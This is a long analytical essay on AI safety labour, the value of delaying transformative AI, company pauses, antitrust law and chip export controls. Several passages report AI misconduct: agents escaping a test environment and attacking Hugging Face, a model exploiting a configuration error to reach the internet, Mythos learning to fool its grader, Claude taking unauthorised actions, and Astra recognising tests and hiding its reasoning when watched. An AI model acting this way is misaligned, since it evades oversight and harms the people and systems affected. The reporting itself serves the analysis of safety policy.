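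OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that would mean 60 people with agents produce about as much as 100 without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is close to what METR's survey found, although people may be bad at answering such hypothetical questions. If safety researchers gained as much, 1,100 of them would do the work of about 1,800.

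Whether they gain as much depends on money as well as skill. OpenAI puts its median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Giving 600 technical safety researchers that much each would cost $360 million a year. Unlike a university group, OpenAI can run its models for less than the list price.

Safety research may also depend more than other AI research on work that AI does badly. Infobae reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring researchers credited people with all the ideas they named for the company's two latest models, while some researchers on the main stage of training had developed ideas in conversation with an AI system. But one researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long. At Anthropic, Claude's choice of the next research step at difficult points matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of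 the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

Human safety researchers choose to work on safety, often for less pay, while AI agents work on whatever the company running them assigns. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a measure of how the company divides its compute. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the part of that work done by AI.

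About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. If 12% of them were doing safety work, that would be 3,600 agents, more than three times the number of people in the 2025 count, and agents work around the clock. This estimate is crude because the 12% is a share of compute, not of agents. By the same estimate, Anthropic could add another 3,600 agents to safety work with one decision to raise the share to 24%, without hiring anyone, and it could remove them just as easily.

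The 6% may understate Anthropic's safety effort. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* notes that Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it served safety and capabilities equally. Anthropic also says, in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. Even so, the figure suggests that capability research gets most of the new labour.

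Companies can also move existing staff to safety work. OpenAI recorded 77% more human workweeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because it hired more people and partly because existing researchers switched to this work. The increase sped up after a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, and gives this as one reason for building one. It adds that nobody can assume safety will keep pace. Its own records give some reason to doubt that it will, because compute freed from one project doesn't automatically go to safety. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, processor use in one kind of training for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, and work on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

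### The argument for buying time

Most safety researchers work directly on making AI safe. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued that many of them should instead try to delay transformative AI, an approach they called "buying time". They proposed conferences with company researchers, tests that reveal dangerous behaviour in a model, and experiments that make abstract worries about AI concrete enough for an engineer to check. They thought about 20% of alignment researchers were doing such work and wanted 40% to 60% to do it.

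They believed the date depends largely on how worried people at AI companies are and whether those people have practical steps to take. So they agreed that company decisions set the date, and hoped that safety researchers could change those decisions.

One reader reduced the argument to an inequality. Suppose there are *p* safety researchers and *n* years left. One average researcher will do *n* researcher-years of work. If the same person instead delays transformative AI by *m* years, everybody gets *m* more years, which adds *mp* researcher-years. Buying time is the better choice if

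$$mp > n$$

With 1,100 researchers and five years left, *m*, the expected delay from a whole five-year career, has to be more than 5/1,100 of a year, or about 1.7 days. A 1% chance of a delay of five and a half months would be enough. With the 400 people of 2022, the threshold would have been 4.6 days. Each new safety researcher therefore makes a day of delay slightly more valuable, so people who recruit researchers and people who work to delay transformative AI help each other.

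If all 1,100 people just met the threshold of 1.7 days each, they would together delay transformative AI by about five years, so the threshold seems harder to beat than it first sounds.

The inequality also doesn't say how many people should switch, because whoever switches stops doing research. If *q* people buy time and each causes a delay of *m* years, the amount of research is

$$(p-q)(n+qm)$$

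Let *r* stand for *mp*/*n*, the number of research hours that one hour of buying time produces. The total is largest when the share of people who buy time is

$$\frac{q}{p} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2r}$$

The best share is always less than half. In a rough calculation, Larsen and colleagues put *r* between 1.5 and 5. At 1.5, the best share is 17%, below their estimate of the current share. At 5, it is 40%, the bottom of their recommended range. In that case, 440 of today's 1,100 people would together have to postpone transformative AI by ten years, which is very hard to believe because returns would surely diminish long before that.

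Their recommendation therefore needs their other argument, that research ability is very unequal. They think the best alignment researchers are perhaps 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. If so, little research is lost when a median researcher stops doing it, and any delay gives the best researchers more time. They advised people who might be among the best to stay in research, and called their calculation conservative because it left this inequality out. If they are right about the inequality, a share above half could make sense, but they gave no measurement of it and admitted that it is hard to tell early who will be exceptional.

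### An extra year compared with extra people

The workforce is growing, so an extra year at the end has more people in it than any year before. Suppose 1,100 people grow by 25% a year, and transformative AI arrives in three years. The amount of work by then is

$$1{,}100\int_0^3 1.25^t\,dt \approx 4{,}700 \text{ researcher-years}$$

A fourth year adds about 2,400, or 51%. It would have added 33% if the workforce had stayed the same size. Other changes to the same case compare as follows.

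| Case | Researcher-years before transformative AI | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, 25% growth a year | 4,700 | |
| Three years, 50% growth a year | 6,400 | +37% |
| Four years, 25% growth a year | 7,100 | +51% |
| Three years, twice as many people at the start | 9,400 | +100% |

Doubling the workforce's growth rate for three years would help less than having one more year. Doubling the workforce overnight would help more than either, but no one knows how to do that, and the shortage of supervisors would be an obstacle.

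Researcher-years are not interchangeable, although the table treats them as if they were. Some research is parallel, so different people can do different parts of it at once, such as testing 100 models for the same fault. Other research is serial, because each step depends on the result of the last. If a research programme would take the present workforce four years, and half of that work is serial, twice as many people could finish in three years and ten times as many in 2.2 years. No number of people could finish in less than two years. If transformative AI were 18 months away, only a delay would let them finish before it arrived.

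Nobody has measured how much of safety research is serial. If most of it is, delay would help much more than recruitment. The table is a fair guide if most of the research can be done in parallel, for instance because it consists largely of testing models and fixing the problems found.

Larsen and colleagues also think a year just before transformative AI is more valuable than an earlier year, because the field will know more by then and researchers will be able to study systems close to transformative ones. Researchers will also have AI assistants, which the three thought might make a year of alignment research 5 to 10 times as valuable as one in 2022. A company that stops because a test has revealed dangerous behaviour adds time in this late period. Slowing capability research in general spreads the extra time over the whole period before transformative AI, which they thought would bring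 fewer of these benefits.

The growth of AI labour has made this argument stronger. Suppose total safety labour, counting people and AI systems together, grows fivefold a year, as training compute has. A fourth year would then add four times as much work as the first three years combined. Because nearly all the safety work would happen at the very end, even a few weeks of delay could be valuable.

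That conclusion depends on three conditions. The agents would have to be good at safety research itself and not only the routine work around it, they would have to be trustworthy enough for people to rely on their results, and companies would have to use them for safety during the delay. If companies still used 94% of their research compute for capability work, they would not be delaying much. Rules that shut down the most capable models completely would make these agents unavailable for safety research.

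### Replies to the argument

A commenter soon objected that there were about 30,000 capability researchers and 300 alignment researchers, so slowing capability research should be about a hundred times harder than helping alignment research. Someone else replied that the number of capability researchers cancels out of the comparison, since it makes success less likely whichever path a safety researcher chooses.

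Neither is quite right, because the ratio's importance depends on how someone tries to gain time. The ratio doesn't appear in the inequality, but it can affect *m*. Suppose a safety researcher tries to cause a delay by persuading capability researchers to quit, one at a time. If there are 30,000 of them, each departure delays a milestone five years away by about 20 minutes, under the assumptions in the last part of this section. Reaching 1.7 days would take more than 100 departures, so the objection is correct in this case. The objection is much weaker when someone persuades a chief executive to postpone a training run, or a government to require a test, because a single decision then binds everyone who works on the model.

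Persuading one capability researcher to move into safety is also a much easier way to break even, because the recruit adds as many researcher-years as the persuader gave up. The gain comes from a larger safety workforce and has almost nothing to do with the date.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to a sequel, *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), that about half of its suggestions would do more harm than good if many people tried them. He had tested how well at least 19 people could argue for working on AI risk. Two gave a case that he did not find clearly flawed, and he guessed that about 50 people in the world could do so. He expected a large outreach campaign to spread false beliefs about AI and thought it unwise to rely on those beliefs happening to slow companies down.

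He liked the other half of the suggestions, such as safety standards and coordination between companies. But he thought safety and governance teams inside the companies were already doing these things and were far better placed to. An outsider often doesn't know what a company could feasibly agree to.

Shah was on a company safety team and so had reason to think well of them, but he gave a test result where others mostly relied on intuition. The test may have been too strict. Another commenter pointed out that a person can do useful research without being able to defend every step of the case for it, and could probably learn to make that case in a few months. LawrenceC argued that a general sense that AI risk is real has some value even if the arguments behind it are imperfect. Shah agreed, but replied that it could also lead people to guard against the wrong danger. He stressed that his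 main claim was about scale, and that a few people could do most of these things well but hundreds could not.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where both posts appeared, went further in a reply to Larsen and colleagues. He thought many attempts to buy time shorten timelines, because people who hear how powerful AI will be often want to help build it. He also worried that a community organised around persuasion would start to exaggerate and lose its ability to think clearly. Yet he counted buying time among the best things he could do himself, so he was objecting to the advice as a plan for a whole community.

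These replies weaken the argument most where the inequality looks strongest, because the number of researchers multiplies the effect of a mistake as well as a success. Someone who accidentally brings transformative AI forward by 1.7 days loses the field as much work as an average researcher does in five years. With a threshold that low, whether a person's expected effect is positive matters more than its exact size, and for most people nobody knows whether it is positive. People with a specific opportunity, such as a test that a company has agreed to act on, have better grounds for trying to delay transformative AI than people who just mean to raise concern.

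### What moving 1,000 people would do to the date

Suppose 1,000 capability researchers move into safety and nothing else changes. The effect on the pace of algorithmic progress comes from the labour term in the models of AI research. With 30,000 researchers and a labour exponent of 0.5, the rate becomes

$$\left(\frac{29{,}000}{30{,}000}\right)^{0.5} \approx 0.983$$

of what it was, a fall of about 1.7%. The exponent of 0.55 that Tadepalli uses gives 1.8%.

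If a milestone is five years away and algorithmic progress supplies half of the growth in effective compute, slowing that progress by 1.7% for all five years would delay the milestone by about 15 days. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress later returns to its old rate, so the delay is only about three days.

The result depends heavily on how many capability researchers there are.

| Capability researchers before the move | Fall in the rate of algorithmic progress | Delay if progress stays slower | Delay if progress recovers |
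|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.7% | 15 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 5% | 7 weeks | 10 days |
| 3,000 | 18% | 6 months | 6 weeks |

In the last row, a third of the people at the frontier have left, which would be extraordinary. Even then, most of the benefit to safety would come from the larger safety workforce. Growing that workforce from 1,100 to 2,100 people adds 5,000 researcher-years of work over five years. A six-month delay adds about 1,100 more, and a 15-day delay adds about 90.

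Companies would also hire replacements. Anthropic alone added more than 4,300 employees in 21 months. At that pace it could fill 1,000 posts in about five months, although finding 1,000 good researchers would take longer. AI agents could take over some of the missing work immediately. But agents still depend on people to choose what to try, so losing the few researchers with the best judgement might slow a company disproportionately.

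## Company decisions on spending, pauses and releases

A company that loses researchers can hire others or hand their work to AI agents, provided it keeps buying compute. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, but chip performance per dollar is growing only 49% a year, so the cost of a leading training run has to rise about 3.4-fold a year for compute to stay on trend. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for three quarters of the growth in training compute and cheaper chips for one quarter.

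### What would happen if budgets stopped growing

If the largest training runs cost $500 million now, the trend implies about $1.7 billion in a year, $5.6 billion in two years and $19 billion in three, and someone has to approve each increase.

If companies kept their budgets flat and relied on cheaper chips, training compute would grow by 49% a year instead of fivefold. A milestone that needs 1,000 times today's effective compute would then arrive nine or ten months later if methods improve tenfold a year, and more than three years later if they improve only twofold. The delays would be longer if having less compute also slowed the improvement of methods.

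The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 could eventually have this effect, but Anthropic still raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That would pay for about 14 training runs at $5.6 billion each, although the company also has to pay for experiments and serving its customers. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the shares soon dipped below their offering price of $83. They closed at $106.45 on 30 November, and in any case a company keeps the money it has raised when its shares fall.

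A fall in share prices mainly makes it more expensive for companies to raise new money. Data centres take so long to build that companies committed much of their spending for 2027 and 2028 before the fall. If investors stay nervous, the effect on training compute would come mostly after 2028 and would be greatest at companies that spend more than they earn.

### From the 2023 letter to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so.

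Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks a pause in 2023 made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argues that nobody would have had a good use for the time, because the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a strong version of the argument that an extra year is worth more late than early. It applies less well to policy, because the 2023 letter called for developers to spend the six months agreeing on shared safety protocols, and they could have done that without a dangerous model to study.

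Amodei changed his mind in 2026 for two reasons. First, AI had begun to speed up AI research, which he feared could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that more capable agents that are equally misaligned could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months.

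He proposes pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its promises. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other developers to do the same.

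Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. Companies' slowdowns so far have been much shorter.

### OpenAI's pauses

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

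OpenAI announced a broader slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when it moved work into more secure environments.

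OpenAI was responding to the incident and to evidence about Astra, a forthcoming model. On 7 August it had concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of ability at cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the lower "High" level, and also during development for Critical models. The test result therefore slowed Astra's training as well as its release.

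The pause probably delayed OpenAI's progress by much less than two weeks. Other models used most of the processor time freed by the restrictions on Astra, so the net loss in the kind of training that OpenAI measured was only about 9%, or just over one day's worth in two weeks. Work on weaker models may be a poor substitute for work on the best one, so the actual delay was somewhere between one and fourteen days.

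The new safeguards could delay AI progress more than the pause did, because they are permanent. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. If that overhead applied to all of the company's compute, each later milestone would come about 17 days late, assuming tenfold yearly progress in methods. It applies to only part of the compute, so the delay should be shorter.

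The second pause began because a research model used a configuration error in September to gain limited access to the internet, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September and started again on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* adds that the pause also covered the company's internal use of these models. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environment. They succeeded by exploiting software flaws that nobody had known about.

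By November OpenAI had made some of these emergency measures routine. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access and requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had slowed parts of its work before the July incident. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to fool the process that graded it. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the sets of tasks that models practise on, for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes moving roughly 150 product engineers, along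 with researchers who had been working on training, to security, reliability and privacy. Most teams had returned to their old work by early summer.

In July and August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during tests. Anthropic then paused some cybersecurity tests and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping.

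Anthropic's longest training delay came in November, when the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in the second part of his essay. According to Global News, he attributed it to a higher standard of safety and said that no incident had caused it. The company used the time to move people into security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

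UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Amodei expects that research to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all.

The same essay announced that for 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research that aims to make future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security research are exempt. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than the one his company has adopted. He has said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

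Outsiders have no good way to check Anthropic's account of the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. The one piece of supporting evidence is a securities filing from 26 October, before Anthropic's listing, in which the company told investors that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month and warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule.

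Embedded evaluators could eventually do the checking, but thezvi argues that AI companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the summer's pauses were a good first step, but he wanted pacing that is predictable, verifiable and common to all frontier developers.

### How far the delays could move the date

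If a company stops all work for six weeks and then resumes where it left off, it reaches every later milestone six weeks late. If some work continues, the delay is shorter. The company therefore loses at most the length of the pause, unless the pause also damages the company, for example by driving away customers whose payments would have funded the next model.

| Decision | Length | Trigger | What continued | Upper bound on delay |
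|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August 2026 | The July incident and Astra's cyber ability | Smaller training runs, evaluations | 14 days, or more if the hold on the largest run is included |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions during tests | Other training | Several weeks |
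| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its strongest models | 20 September to 1 October 2026 | A model gained limited internet access | Security tests by AI agents | 11 days |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks, November 2026 to January 2027 | No incident; higher safety standard | Smaller-scale research | Six weeks, unless Anthropic extends it |
| Anthropic bars new models from capability research | 14 days after training each frontier model | Concern about recursive self-improvement | Safety research; older models' work | 14 days per model |
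| Anthropic holds general releases of new frontier models | Open-ended, announced November 2026 | Weak detection of misuse | Training and research | None directly |

Most of these bounds are generous. While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its researchers keep improving their methods, and the run that starts in January can use those improvements. If methods improve tenfold a year, six weeks of work makes training about 30% more efficient. That recovers about 25 of the 42 days, leaving a delay of about 17 days. Methods may improve more slowly without a new large model to test them on, and Anthropic would then recover less time.

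The 14-day rule probably delays progress even less, because the previous model can continue doing research. If a new model would make Anthropic's research 20% faster than the old one does, keeping it out of that research for 14 days loses a little over two days of progress. If it would double the speed, the loss is seven days. The rule therefore constrains research more as AI does more of the work, which is presumably its purpose.

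Anthropic's six-week delay and one 14-day wait add up to at most eight weeks. OpenAI's two full pauses add up to 25 days. The two totals can't be combined, because the companies work in parallel and the date depends on whichever gets there first. One extra year, the lower end of what Amodei hopes for, would take almost nine six-week delays by the leading company.

Flat budgets would have a far larger effect than any of these pauses, even if methods improved rapidly. But companies chose the pauses to fix particular security problems, so the comparison is slightly unfair. Gaining time before transformative AI was at most a secondary aim of the two OpenAI pauses.

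### Delays to release

A company's researchers can still use a finished model that it withholds from the public. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches quotes. He thought the company had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The delay was longer than the one to pretraining, but it did not stop the model from helping with research inside the company.

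Delaying releases for safety also predates the pacing debate. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude's release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Delaying a model's release could make transformative AI arrive later or sooner. It could arrive later because the company has less money for its next model and competitors can't train their own models on this one's outputs. But the company can also do research on the chips that would have served customers. If investors cover the lost revenue, a company that keeps its best model to itself could even make faster progress than one that sells it.

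Global News reports that Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. Holding a model back from a company's own staff affects the date of transformative AI more than delaying a public release does, because it directly reduces how much help researchers get from AI, as the 14-day rule does.

Part of the summer's slowdown ended when OpenAI released Astra, although outside testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe. According to Rodriguez (2026), in an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The extra time had improved OpenAI's security but had not shown whether Astra was aligned.

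### When rivals carry on

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September pause began. It released two more models on 9 November, and had originally planned to start pretraining its next model that month. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases show that customers could turn to other companies' models, but not how fast any company was training at the time, because companies train models months before releasing them.

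How much one company's pause delays the whole field depends on its lead. Let *d* be the length of the pause and *L* the lead over the next developer, both in months. If the next developer carries on at its usual speed, the first company to reach a given milestone gets there later by

$$\min(d, L)$$

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the field by six weeks, because the company is still ahead when it resumes. A six-month pause delays the field by only three months, because the runner-up overtakes it at that point. A pause by a company that is not in the lead does not delay the field.

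A company with a clear lead can use part of that lead for safety work and delay the field by that amount, so the common claim that a pause by one company achieves nothing is too strong. The claim is true of companies that are level with their rivals, and largely true of long pauses. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt development whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, it promised to still keep to that commitment if it had a substantial lead.

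Companies' leads over their competitors are short and hard to measure. WPXI reports that Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that has just given up six weeks of a three-month lead may be unwilling to give up another six. It can also be mistaken in thinking it is ahead, because its competitors don't announce what they are training.

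Rodriguez argues that pausing will become harder as AI takes over research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its rivals would gain a month on it. If a rival's AI could do all the research, the rival might make several months' progress, at today's rate, during the same pause. OpenAI would still fall only a month further behind in time if it later progressed just as quickly from the same point. But the gap in capability would be much larger, and executives, customers and generals are likely to care more about that.

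### Followers who copy the leader

Many rivals distil the leader's models, copy its methods or learn from its products which ideas work, so if the leader stops, they have nothing new to copy. The formula above leaves this out because it assumes that rivals don't need the leader.

Suppose the runner-up is three months behind and moves as fast as the leader when it has someone to follow, but only half as fast when it doesn't. The leader then pauses for six months. The runner-up catches up after three months and slows to half speed, so when the pause ends it is ahead by only six weeks of normal progress. The old leader resumes at full speed and overtakes it three months later. From then on, every milestone comes six months later than it would have without the pause. If the runner-up could move at full speed without following anyone, the delay would be only three months.

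This reply works best when one developer is well ahead and the others mostly imitate it, and is weaker when several companies make their own discoveries, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. A pause on releases may affect Chinese developers that rely on distillation more than a pause on training, because they can't copy an unreleased model.

Rivals may also copy the caution. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. As an example of imitation, thezvi cites OpenAI's promise of access for embedded evaluators, which followed Anthropic's. But he objects that Anthropic also draws other companies into a race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and he considers its safety practices too weak to justify this.

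There is less evidence that companies copy each other's pauses. In August, while OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training because of incidents involving its own models. OpenAI's September pause also followed an incident of its own. So far these companies seem to have reacted mainly to their own problems, though Anthropic's November delay may be the exception.

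### Safety rules with exceptions for competition

Frontier developers have written rules about when they will hold a model back, and some of these rules allow exceptions depending on what competitors do. Rodriguez cites a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework under which the company might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

Anthropic dropped its own commitment because, it argued, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Transformer adds that Anthropic saw little benefit in withholding its models if others were releasing dangerous ones. Anthropic also thought that staying at the frontier let it do better safety research and gave it more influence over regulation.

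That reasoning has some merit, but it can justify carrying on almost regardless of the danger, because each company can point to another that would go ahead. A rule with this exception fails when several developers have dangerous models at the same time, which is when a slowdown would be most useful.

The written rules have also been a poor guide to what companies do. Anthropic dropped the stricter commitment, then postponed its pretraining run nine months later without an incident forcing it to. Executives were free to slow down, but they can also change their minds in January. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought.

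### Antitrust law

Companies that fear losing ground by slowing down alone could agree to slow down together, but such an agreement could be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow down as a promise between competitors to limit output.

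Some such agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. These include price fixing and "naked" restrictions on output, whose only purpose is to restrict production. Courts judge other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The firm thinks hardly any safety justification, however compelling, would save an agreement that a court considered a naked restriction.

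If developers promised each other to slow down capability research, they would run a serious risk of breaking the law. The risk would be much lower if they paid for safety research jointly and each decided separately how fast to develop its models, but that agreement would leave out the promise that would delay transformative AI. Existing exemptions, such as the one in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, give only partial protection.

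Shared checkpoints fall between these two cases. They require a model that shows some dangerous ability to pass agreed safety tests before its developer goes further. Amodei's proposal could also include limits on training compute, on the kinds of training run allowed and on the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight thinks each of these raises its own antitrust questions. Embedded evaluators don't raise these questions, because a company can invite them in without making an agreement with a competitor.

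Both leading companies nevertheless want coordination. OpenAI has said it will work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support". It also wants international agreement on how to decide when development should slow or stop. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass people, which developers would raise as safety methods improve. They wanted the whole industry to adopt common guidelines so that careful companies would not lose to careless ones. UA.News notes that they did not explain what governments would do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

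The Sherman Act makes it risky for companies to promise each other longer pauses than those of 2026. Amodei accepts this, and in a footnote to his first essay he suggests that governments could mediate between the companies or waive the antitrust restrictions. The Act doesn't prevent a company from slowing down by itself, so it can't explain why the 2026 pauses were so short.

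## Government decisions on chips, releases and regulation

A government can slow down every developer in its territory with one order, so competitors don't have to promise each other anything. It can also speed them all up. How far a decision moves the date of transformative AI depends mostly on which stage of AI development it affects:

- Decisions about the supply of compute, such as export controls on chips or permits for data centres, can move the date in either direction, because they change how much developers can train and test.
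- Limits on training would delay the date most directly. A government could cap the size of training runs or restrict the use of AI in AI research, but neither the United States nor the European Union has done so.
- Restrictions on release usually delay the date only a little, because the developer can still use the model for research.
- Rules about use, such as the approval of medical AI, have hardly any effect on what the best models can do, but they can delay the date at which AI transforms the economy.

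### Export controls and the American lead

Export controls on chips are the best-measured case, because for years they have left Chinese developers with far less compute than American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* explains that since 2019 the US and Dutch governments have kept China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML builds. US rules also cover the best AI chips and, since December 2024, the fast memory they use. The United States now makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

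Chinese developers have more compute than that ratio suggests, because they also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the leading US labs have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, the institute used the past relationship between compute and capabilities to estimate that this advantage should put the American labs about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation should shorten that lead by about 6.5 months, based on scarce evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distilling its R1 model.

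That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the observed one. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has observed the 13-month lead. If both countries' methods are equally good, the formula for the delay from a one-off cut in compute also gives the lead from having more of it. For 16 times the compute to give a 13-month lead, effective compute has to grow about 13-fold a year. Training compute grows fivefold a year, so methods would have to become about 2.6 times as efficient each year. Other plausible rates give very different leads.

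| Algorithmic progress per year | Lead from 16 times the compute | Months left for distillation to explain, if the observed lead is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 14 months | 7 |
| 2.6× | 13 months | 6 |
| 10× | 8.5 months | 1.5 |
| 50× | 6 months | None |

A seven-month gap is therefore consistent with slow algorithmic progress and a lot of copying, or with fast progress and little copying. Either way, having a sixteenth of the compute sets a developer back by between six and 14 months. That is a substantial delay, but it takes an enormous difference in compute to produce it. A government that wanted a delay of several years would have to stop compute from growing, because even a very large one-off cut would not be enough.

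### How much Chinese labs gain from copying

Distillation probably helps Chinese firms. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Chinese firms can train on the results. After DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap between American and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation.

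Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at other ways a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute might keep up. The lab could invent better methods, but experiments need compute too, and richer labs can pay more for talent. It could also copy other labs' ideas, but they can do the same. The essay suggests that distillation helps most, perhaps cutting the compute needed several-fold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold gap. It notes that the evidence is limited.

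In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) disagrees with the claim that Chinese progress would slow substantially without access to American models. He thinks distilled data gives a model a good start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese labs' progress. A single estimate for all of China also hides large differences. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that distillation helps enormously with some capabilities and much less with others. The blog Interconnected argues that China's big technology companies need distillation less than start-ups do, because they have more data of their own.

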